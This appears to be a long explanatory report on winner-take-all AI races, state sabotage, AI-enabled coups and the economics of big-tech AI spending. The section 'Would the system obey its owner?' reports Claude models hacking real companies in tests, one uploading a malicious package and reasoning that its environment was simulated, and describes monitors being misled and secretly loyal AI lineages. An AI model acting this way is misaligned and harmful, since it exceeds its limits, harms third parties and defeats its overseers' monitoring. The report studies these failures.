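The government can also take control of the company's property. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of all material that could fuel an atomic bomb. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this without Congress. A company with a superintelligence to help its lawyers might win such a case too, but it could lose half of a four-month lead if it went two months without its computers.

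The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president require suppliers to fill government orders before those of other customers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an American superintelligence project that would use the law to direct AI chips to a compound in the desert. Officials could use it to take chips away from the leading company or to give that company chips that would have gone to others.

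A government would have to recognize the danger in time, and the company could make that difficult. It might offer the military new weapons or warn that any restriction would let China win. A government that relied on the system for cyberdefense would also hesitate to turn it off. If the government did take over, the superintelligence would still exist, and the state would have the same advantage over other countries that the company had been trying to get over its competitors.

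### Sabotage by rival states

Other countries might sabotage a developer that is far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system, because they would be at its mercy if it kept control and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. They expect rivals to sabotage the project before it reaches that point, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

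The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would begin by reading the developer's internal messages. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that didn't work, a state could openly attack the data centers' cooling or power supply, bomb the buildings, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

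Moving the data centers underground would be a poor defense, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Construction would take three to five times as long, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage afterwards.

Sabotage can work without destroying anything important. An attack that sets the leader back four months eliminates a four-month lead, so sabotage is a much greater threat to a developer with a lead like today's than to one that is years ahead.

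It is less clear that states would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government would also have to know when to strike. A takeoff driven by better software could happen inside existing data centers and look like ordinary business from outside. If it took only two months, the government might still be debating what to do when it ended. Striking early would risk a war over a system that might never have become superintelligent.

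Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the threat clearer and safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, putting data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. An AI inspector might protect the developer's secrets by reporting only whether a site complied. Inspections would help a foreign government tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service, but a developer trying to win in secret would have good reason to refuse them.

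### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and use them to argue against racing.

The first obstacle is war. A system that gave one country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. A nuclear power that saw such a system coming would have good reason to steal the research or attack. Stealing it would let the rival keep up, so the leader would never get its advantage. The rival has more reason to attack if its spies can't steal the research.

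The leader could avoid this dilemma if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide its progress, or if the rivals thought they might win themselves. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely, given how much electricity, equipment and staff the project would need. If the race were close enough for the rivals to think they might win, the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

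If a system could give its developer a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be both worse and more likely. The system could overpower the world's armies. To get so far ahead, it would have to improve extremely fast, since rivals would have time to copy or sabotage slower progress. Methods of control that worked on one version might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones. Even if the system's owners kept control, they would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman note that those owners could be a single company.

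They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but then holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma.) A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing, so it should hold back if *q* is greater than 1/9.

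Those payoffs are arbitrary, and another of their examples is less hopeful. In it, a country estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it doesn't. If the country considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race.

A company can escape the trap more easily than a government can. Katzke and Futerman dismiss the possibility that rivals are unaware of the stakes, because a government would then have nobody to race against. But even then, a company can race against other companies for profit. It could build a superintelligence while foreign governments still thought of AI as a commercial product, and they might not attack in time.

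### Would the system obey its owner?

fc417fc802's proposal needs a system that works for its owner with superhuman skill and respects limits on what it may reveal. In 2026, some of the best models were much better at pursuing a task than at respecting its limits.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

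Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account with PyPI, the public library that supplies most software written in Python, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

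Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped attacking when it realized its target was real, but continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

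AISI investigated a separate incident from July, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the institute's own tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

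These models reasoned their way around limits in order to finish their tasks, and none was trying to take power from its owner. That is still a serious problem for a company that needs a system to keep secrets. A system told to help customers and protect the company's methods might conclude that a particular disclosure didn't count as a breach. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the tests asked for cyberattacks and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products.

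A system that became better at keeping secrets from outsiders could also hide things from its owner. To withhold information well, it has to work out who is asking and why, predict what that person could learn from an answer, and leave out the important part without making the answer look incomplete. The hidden limits on Fable 5 already made it hard for researchers to tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best the model could do. If a superintelligence gave its owner slightly bad advice about how to inspect it, the owner might not be able to tell either.

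The owner has advantages over a customer because it can read the system's reasoning, examine its internal activity and rerun the same situation many times, as Anthropic did after the incidents. But the reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors designed to catch sabotage and recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion, that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

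*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let UK AISI monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. These are problems with today's models, and a superintelligence would be much better at finding gaps in the monitoring.

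As a last resort, the developer could switch the system off, but in a race it would lose ground to its rivals. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that can either trade with people or steal from them. People can punish it by limiting its electricity or computing power, but the threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt them less than putting up with the theft. A developer with a four-month lead would lose all of it by shutting the system down for four months. The developer might therefore ignore warning signs that would make one without rivals stop.

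Thompson is fairly optimistic about a superintelligence that nobody can punish. If it expected to stay in power for a long time, it might take only part of what people produce, like a dictator who would rather tax a country than loot it. This depends on people still producing something the system wants. Even then, the system would tax its former owner along with everyone else.

### If the system obeys too few people

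Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with the opposite danger, that people keep control of the AI and a few of them use it to seize a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced them, it might obey one person.

The AI systems' loyalty could also be secret. In Forethought's example, a chief executive replaces the company's staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation then builds the next with the same loyalty. Eventually the company supplies the military with systems that pass every safety test and later carry out a coup. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

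In a third route, a few people with exclusive access to a superintelligence could use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political takeover. This doesn't require the government or the military to be using AI beforehand. A company that withholds the system from competitors creates much of this exclusive access. If it also limits access among its own staff to prevent leaks, fewer people will be able to notice a plot. Forethought considers the danger significantly higher if one project is far ahead. It wants developers to share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups, whereas a company trying to win everything would keep them to itself.

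Spreading the technology has its own risks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, and that smaller groups will then be able to disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment. But disrupting infrastructure is much easier than taking and keeping power, and the country's defenders would have the same tools.

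The plotters would also have to trust their AI system completely. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup would make it very easy for a disobedient AI to take power for itself, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

### Delay and defeat

Shortages of chips, slow experiments and reluctant customers only delay a leader. If the leader were four months ahead, the delay would probably last long enough for rivals to catch up, but a leader five years ahead could wait for its factories to be built. These obstacles would also do little to stop a leader that could win by hacking or persuasion.

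Governments can defeat a developer no matter how far ahead it is, provided they understand the danger and act while they still control their own people and machines. Foreign sabotage is more likely to delay a developer, which is enough to defeat one that is only slightly ahead.

Losing control of its system would defeat a developer however far ahead it was. A developer with a lead of several years could spend a year checking that its system was obedient, but one that was four months ahead would lose its lead if the checks took longer than that.

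## Why would a company pay for a scenario it thinks unlikely?

Because leads are a few months long and a leader can fail in so many ways, an executive could reasonably think that no company will win everything. Some executives still consider spending too little on AI a worse mistake than spending too much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes his example of a company that prepares for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three. Zuckerberg said such a company would be "out of position" for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

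The loss Zuckerberg described was a missed opportunity, not Meta's destruction by a rival. He acknowledged that the company's survival doesn't depend on AI's success, and he thought a collapse like the ones after the railroad and dot-com booms was "definitely a possibility".

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. In Paris in February 2025, he said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Baystreet.ca's *Google CEO says biggest risk in AI is 'missing out'*. But he also told the BBC that the industry can "overshoot" and that no company would be immune if the boom collapsed, Quartz reported.

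Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries much more about overspending. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if that continued. In his example, a shortfall of $200 billion, about the amount Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend, would bankrupt the company. If it bought $1 trillion of computing power a year in expectation of that growth and took in only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save it.

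### The spending of 2026

Four large technology companies plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital, meaning long-lasting assets such as data centers and chips, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent from July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
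| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

At its planned rate, Meta would spend $200 billion in about 17 months. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for these assets, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

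Fitzgerald also found no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's and Google's October earnings calls. On Amazon's call, chief executive Andy Jassy defended the spending as a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said the company could fund it. The silence about superintelligence is weak evidence of what executives believe, because a company that hoped to eliminate its competitors would have legal reasons not to say so. Amodei said on the podcast that his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly".

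### Zuckerberg's essay against a single owner

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026, Zuckerberg predicted that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all others. He said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that this kind of centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

In the essay, Zuckerberg described how a single lab could win. He suggested that a self-improving system could theoretically find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. If so, a lab with about 1% of the world's computing power could match everyone else combined. To prevent this, he proposed that Meta, other labs and cloud companies together build a great deal of computing power, use enough of it for self-improvement to stay competitive, and let ordinary people direct the rest.

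More computers alone would be a poor defense against a hundredfold gain in efficiency. If everyone else doubled their computing power, the lab would only have to double its own 1% to match them again. The defense works if the other labs make the same discovery or copy it soon. Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies absorb each other's innovations within months, but such fast copying also makes a single winner less likely.

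He also gave a more ordinary reason for racing. People always want the most advanced model, or the best one at a given price, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". A company that accepts this could spend heavily without believing that anyone will ever win everything.

The essay's conclusions also suit Meta. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the company has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would therefore benefit if the leaders had to share. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about the importance of open-source AI, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Zuckerberg may still be right about the danger, but a public essay with policy requests in it is limited evidence of why Meta's board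 approved the data centers.

### Insurance and a bet on the prize

A company that spends in case one developer wins everything could be trying to avoid ruin or trying to win. The same data center might serve both goals, but the two goals justify very different amounts of spending.

As an illustration, take a company worth $2 trillion that is considering an AI program. The program would cost $200 billion more than it would earn in ordinary business. Let *p* be the probability that some company wins everything, and let *r* be how much the program would reduce this company's chance of ruin if that happened. As insurance, the program is worth its cost if

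*p* × *r* × $2 trillion > $200 billion,

which means that *p* × *r* must be more than 10%. Now suppose that the winner gets a prize worth $50 trillion and that the program raises the company's chance of being the winner by *w*. As a bet, the program is worth its cost if

*p* × *w* × $50 trillion > $200 billion,

so *p* × *w* only has to be more than 0.4%. The prize is 25 times as large as the company, so the required probability is 25 times smaller.

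To see what this means for *p*, suppose that four equally strong companies run such programs, that one of them wins if anyone does, and that the winner ruins the rest. A company with a program then has a 25% chance of winning, and a company without one has no chance, so *r* and *w* are both 25%.

| Chance that one company wins everything | Value of the program as insurance | Value of the program as a bet |
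|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50 million | $1.25 billion |
| 1.2% | $6 billion | $150 billion |
| 2% | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| 40% | $200 billion | $5 trillion |

The bet breaks even when the scenario has a 1.6% chance and the insurance when it has a 40% chance, so a scenario can be far too unlikely to justify the insurance and still justify the bet. But giving each of the argument's four factual premises a one-in-three chance puts the scenario at 1.2%, slightly too low for the bet, and giving each a one-in-ten chance puts it at 0.01%, far too low for either.

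The insurance looks better if keeping up is enough to prevent anyone from winning, as Zuckerberg hopes. The program would then remove the danger completely, and the scenario would only have to be 10% likely for the program to be worth its cost. But few people would call a 10% chance of losing the whole company a tail risk.

Building one's own AI also differs from ordinary insurance because it makes a loss less likely rather than paying out after one, much as a sprinkler system makes serious fire damage less likely. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called this "self-protection" in a 1972 paper. Meta's data centers are self-protection and would help its shareholders little if a rival won anyway. Google's stake in Anthropic is closer to real insurance, because it could pay out if Anthropic won.

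It is uncertain how much $200 billion would improve a company's chances. Amodei told his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that spending on research brings diminishing returns. In his simplified example, a company has $100 billion of computing power a year and uses half of it for research. If it raised that share to 70%, each dollar of the extra $20 billion would be worth much less than each dollar of the first $50 billion. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would bring much more than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Both could be right, because a slightly better model may be worth little to customers but still decide a very close race.

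### Invented probabilities and huge prizes

The case for the bet relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous prize, and nobody has measured either. The extreme form of this problem is called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a vast reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make paying look like a good deal.

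A board that hears about a $50 trillion prize should consider whether the figure has been inflated to justify the investment. It is not absurd. Patel put the wages of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, so a company whose AI could do most of their work might be worth that much. But if taxes, regulation or nationalization left the winner with only a tenth of it, *p* × *w* would have to exceed 4% instead of 0.4%. An advocate could bring the threshold back to 0.4% by raising the assumed prize to $500 trillion, but that is more than all the world's productive physical capital is worth today, and the board would be right to be suspicious.

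One defense of the bet is that a 1% or 2% chance is far higher than the chances in Pascal's mugging. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and drug companies pay for research that usually fails. But they can estimate the odds from many earlier fires and drug trials, while there are no earlier superintelligences to learn from. One well-informed director could put the chance of a single winner at 0.1% and another at 10%, and neither would contradict any data. Under the table's assumptions, the program would be worth $12.5 billion to the first director and $1.25 trillion to the second.

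The directors can at least agree in advance on what would change their estimates. If one developer's research sped up while its rivals' did not, they should raise the probability of a single winner, and if rivals kept catching up within weeks, they should lower it. By this standard, the evidence from 2026 counts against a single winner. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) reports that executives at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly call the race neck and neck. Amodei expects AI to end up with three or four main companies, like cloud computing, because the business is very expensive to enter but lacks the network effects that made Facebook dominant.

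A company that counts a 1% chance of winning everything when deciding whether to invest should also count unlikely outcomes that weigh against investing, such as a 1% chance that the government takes over a successful system or that the company loses control of it.

### When the spending could ruin the company

A company that borrows heavily to protect itself may become more likely to fail. With a 2% chance of a single winner and an *r* of 25%, the program lowers the risk of ruin by half a percentage point. If the debt raises the risk of an ordinary bankruptcy by one percentage point, the company is in more danger than before. The investment might still have a good expected value, but it would no longer work as insurance.

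Meta could survive a very large mistake. It reported quarterly operating income of $18.8 billion on its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), so a $200 billion loss would equal about two years and eight months of operating income at that rate. But its margin of safety has become thinner, because its debt has risen by more than its cash and marketable securities. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its debt rose from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion, while its cash and marketable securities rose from $44.4 billion to $90.3 billion.

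A start-up is in danger whether it spends or not. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) points out that many AI companies lose money quickly and depend on investors. A company that falls behind its competitors can lose its investors' support and have to shut down or sell itself. For a start-up's owners, this danger is more pressing than an unlikely catastrophe.

The ordinary risk of running out of money gives a start-up a much better reason to buy insurance than the prospect of winner-take-all superintelligence does. Suppose a start-up would have a 40% chance of collapse if it fell behind, and heavy spending would cut this to 20%. The spending would be worth up to a fifth of the company's value, even if superintelligence never arrived. So when a founder calls the race existential, the risk of running out of money may be enough to explain both the word and the spending.

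### Paying for the right to continue

Companies seldom have to commit the whole sum at the start. Economists use the term "real option" for an investment that gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. Suppose the $200 billion program is split into $50 billion now and $150 billion later, and the company will pay the second part only if it sees signs that a single winner is emerging. If the chance of seeing those signs is 1%, the program costs $51.5 billion on average. On the assumptions used above, the bet is worth $125 billion, which is too little to justify committing $200 billion at once but more than enough to justify the staged program. As insurance, the program is worth only $5 billion, so it isn't worth buying even in stages.

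Zuckerberg defended Meta's spending in similar terms on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). If superintelligence came early, he said, Meta would be ready for it. If it took longer, Meta would use the computers to improve its existing business, and in the worst case it would build more slowly for a while, until it needed all the capacity it had built. Susan Li, the finance chief, said Meta was preparing data center sites so that it could add capacity quickly, and forming partnerships that gave it "option value". By July 2026, other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing power for significantly more than Meta had paid.

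Even if no winner emerges, the net cost of being prepared may be a small part of what Meta spends, provided it can use or resell most of what it buys. But computers lose value while they sit unused. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, so a server bought three years too early loses half its useful life before it is needed. Meta would also find fewer buyers if demand for AI fell, which is when it would most want to sell.

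Another weakness of the staged program is that it depends on a warning. Amodei said that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so a company that waited for signs of a two-month takeoff would get its computers long after the takeoff was over. Zuckerberg's answer is to build early, but that gives up the savings from waiting.

Some of the spending is also hard to stop. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Alphabet may be able to resell or renegotiate some of this, but a company that has promised to buy doesn't have the right to decline that an option would give it.

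### Shareholders who own all the contenders

Someone who owns shares in every contender has much less reason to pay for any one company's survival. If Alphabet won everything and ruined Meta, a person with shares in both might gain overall. That person would also gain little if Meta spent $200 billion to take some of Alphabet's chance of winning.

Directors don't have to consider how their decisions affect shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, sued Zuckerberg and other Meta directors, alleging that they pursued the company's profits at the expense of the wider economy, and therefore of his other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Meta's directors can therefore spend money to help Meta survive, even if many of its owners would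 be about as well off without it.

The people making the decisions are also less diversified than the average pension fund. A founder's fortune and an executive's job depend mostly on one company. The eventual winner might be a private company whose shares ordinary investors cannot buy.

### Ordinary demand

Companies might be spending this much simply because they can't meet customers' demand for AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

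By a rough calculation, demand for Google's cloud services could cover much of the cost of its infrastructure spending without a superintelligence. About 65% of its recent infrastructure investment went into servers and networking equipment, which last about six years. The rest went into data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. If those last 20 years on average, $200 billion of spending costs about $25 billion a year in wear and tear. Google Cloud had revenue of about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so doubling it added about $60 billion a year, though that also has to pay for electricity, staff and any chips that Google sells. If Google keeps spending at this rate, the yearly cost will rise by another $25 billion each year until the oldest servers wear out, and the cloud business will have to keep growing to match.

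Some of the demand for computing comes from companies trying to build superintelligence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing and infrastructure for future models as on serving its customers. Amazon and Google earn ordinary cloud revenue when they rent computers to Anthropic, even if Anthropic is renting the computers to try to win a race. A cloud company can therefore profit from other people's belief in a single winner without sharing it.

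Meta's spending is harder to explain by customer demand. It spends the least of the four companies, but its capital spending was 51% of its revenue in the second quarter. Alphabet's was about 41% in the third quarter, and Alphabet can rent out computers through its large cloud business. Meta can still explain its spending by its advertising business, where revenue grew by 27% and executives credit AI with making the advertisements more effective. Zuckerberg has also said that Meta would rather build products with its computing power than sell it, because the profit margins are higher, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*.

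### Managers' ambition

A bet that is bad for a company could still attract the people who approve the spending, because they may gain more from winning, or lose less from failing, than the company does. Zuckerberg, for example, owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to a headline that Fortune ran alongside Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026). If Meta wasted $200 billion and its value fell by the same amount, he would lose about $26 billion and the other shareholders about $174 billion. If Meta won, he would control the company that had superintelligence.

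Mark Zuckerberg has previously supported expensive projects for years. Reality Labs, which makes Meta's virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, lost almost $18 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $2 billion, even though no rival was threatening to ruin Meta with a better headset.

Chief executives with small shareholdings may invest to protect their reputations. An executive who overspends along with every competitor can blame the whole industry, but one who alone misses a historically important technology cannot. An executive with this motive could make the same remarks about the risk of "missing out" while thinking the spending was probably too high.

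Honest optimism could also lead to overspending. Trout mentions overconfidence and the winner's curse as problems in the AI industry. The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the companies that spend most on AI may be those whose leaders most overestimate its value.

### How to tell the motives apart

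As long as customers want more computing power than companies can build, all of these motives lead to more data centers. If that changed, they would lead to different decisions.

| Motive | If customers' demand fell | If a rival got far ahead | When chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | Build less | Build less if customers left for the rival | Use them wherever they earn the most |
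| Insurance against ruin | Keep building enough to stay competitive | Spend more to catch up, or buy a stake in the rival | Reserve enough for research to keep up |
| Bet on the prize | Keep building if superintelligence still looked near | Stop if winning became hopeless | Put research ahead of paying customers |
| Managers' ambition | Keep building while money is available | Continue even if winning became hopeless | Favor the leaders' own projects |

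A fall in demand would be especially informative about why Meta is spending. Zuckerberg has said that Meta would slow its building in the worst case. If demand fell and Meta kept expanding at a loss, ordinary business could no longer explain the spending. To tell whether Meta was betting on superintelligence or acting out of ambition, an investor could then watch whether its spending changed in response to new evidence about superintelligence.

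Companies already have some of the evidence. Before approving a data center, a board presumably sees a forecast of the project's earnings. The company doesn't need a winner-take-all scenario to justify the project if the forecast shows a good return from cloud customers and advertisers alone. If it shows a loss that only superintelligence could make up, the board is betting on superintelligence, whatever its executives tell investors. Records of how much computing power the company uses for research, and how much revenue it turns down to do so, would show how large the bet is.

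A company's willingness to share its technology would help show whether it is buying insurance or betting on winning. If it only wants to avoid ruin, it should be happy for several developers to have equally good systems, but if it wants the prize, it should keep its best system to itself. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that can run on a personal computer. The release fits his stated aim of preventing a single winner, but a company trailing its rivals might also do this to weaken them. The motives would be easier to distinguish if Meta took the lead and then had to decide whether to publish the weights of its best model.

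## Can investors protect themselves by owning AI shares?

Individuals can't build their own superintelligence, as a company might if it feared a rival's, but they can buy shares in the companies that would profit from one. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates how much ordinary investors would pay for this protection. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the paper from a short outline.

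### Chen's model

Chen divides people into a household, which stands for all ordinary investors, and a group of AI owners. The AI owners are founders and early backers whose private stakes the household can't buy. In a normal year, everyone's consumption grows by 2%. A singularity, which in this model is a sudden jump in what AI can produce, makes the whole economy 50% larger but halves the household's share of it. Since

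0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75,

the household consumes 25% less than before, although the world is much richer.

The stock market offers the household two kinds of shares. AI shares start with 15% of all dividends. A singularity gives them a fifth of what the other shares had, which raises their part to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends rise to

(0.32 ÷ 0.15) × 1.5 = 3.2

times their old level, while other dividends rise to

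(0.68 ÷ 0.85) × 1.5 = 1.2

times theirs.

An extra dollar matters more to the household once it is poorer. Chen uses a standard formula in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power of −4, where the 4 measures how much people dislike risk. After a 25% fall, a dollar therefore counts

0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.2

times as much. (It is a coincidence that AI dividends grow by the same factor.) An AI share that used to pay $1 now pays $3.20, which the household values as highly as it would have valued about $10 before. Another share that used to pay $1 now pays $1.20, which is worth about $3.80 on the same scale.

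If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would sell for about 9.5 times their yearly dividends. The table gives the prices when a singularity is possible, with AI shares first and other shares second. The columns differ in how likely a singularity is to cause human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | No extinction risk | 5% extinction risk | 10% extinction risk | 20% extinction risk |
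|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.3 / 9.7 | 10.2 / 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 / 10.1 | 11.4 / 10.0 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 11.0 / 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 / 11.1 | 15.0 / 11.0 | 14.6 / 10.8 | 13.8 / 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 / 12.3 | 20.2 / 12.1 | 19.2 / 11.8 | 17.4 / 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 / 13.3 | 24.8 / 12.9 | 23.2 / 12.6 | 20.5 / 12.0 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times, a ratio of 2.0. If a singularity also has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, the ratio falls to 1.7, because nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

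A 1% annual chance adds up to about 18% over 20 years. The illustrative 1.2% chance of the whole winner-take-all scenario, spread over 12 years, is 0.1% a year, and at that rate AI shares are only about 6% more expensive than other shares. Chen's singularity is more likely than that scenario, though, because it also includes cases where several companies share the gains and the household still ends up poorer.

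Chen's paper contains a shorter formula, but it gives too high a price for AI shares at these probabilities. At a 1% chance, it gives about 76 times dividends instead of 26.5. The formula assumes that every further singularity would multiply AI dividends by 3.2 again, but AI shares can't receive more than 100% of all dividends. A second singularity would raise AI shares from 32% to about 46% of all dividends, so their dividends would only slightly more than double. The table accounts for this limit.

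Most of the difference in price comes from the fear of becoming poorer. If the household's consumption stayed level in a singularity, the same equations would put AI shares at about 11.8 and other shares at 9.7, because AI dividends would still grow faster. The ratios are more informative than the prices themselves, because the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, traded at roughly 80 times their dividends in 2025, far above anything in the table.

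The household's consumption falls by 25% after a singularity even counting what it earns from its shares, so a high price for AI shares doesn't mean that it is protected. The household represents investors as a group, and they can't buy more AI shares because there is nobody to sell them. One investor can do better by owning more AI shares than average. Suppose a family spends $80,000 a year and would lose $20,000 of it. AI shares that pay $9,100 a year now would pay $20,000 more after a singularity. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about $241,000, or three years' spending, which few families that depend on their jobs have available to invest.

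The paper includes an extension in which the household can stop AI development by giving up 1% of its consumption forever. In the paper's example, the household does so even though a singularity that benefits it is more than twice as likely as one that harms it. Chen reports in the preface that the general result behind this example, Proposition 3, is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction is left out. The extension gives extinction a value of zero and every level of consumption a negative value, so extinction ranks above being alive. The share prices in the table don't depend on this proposition.

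### What share and bond prices suggest

If investors are already hedging in this way, AI shares should be unusually expensive. Chen notes that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak evidence of hedging, because technology companies' profits also grew quickly and the S&P 500 contains many of the same companies.

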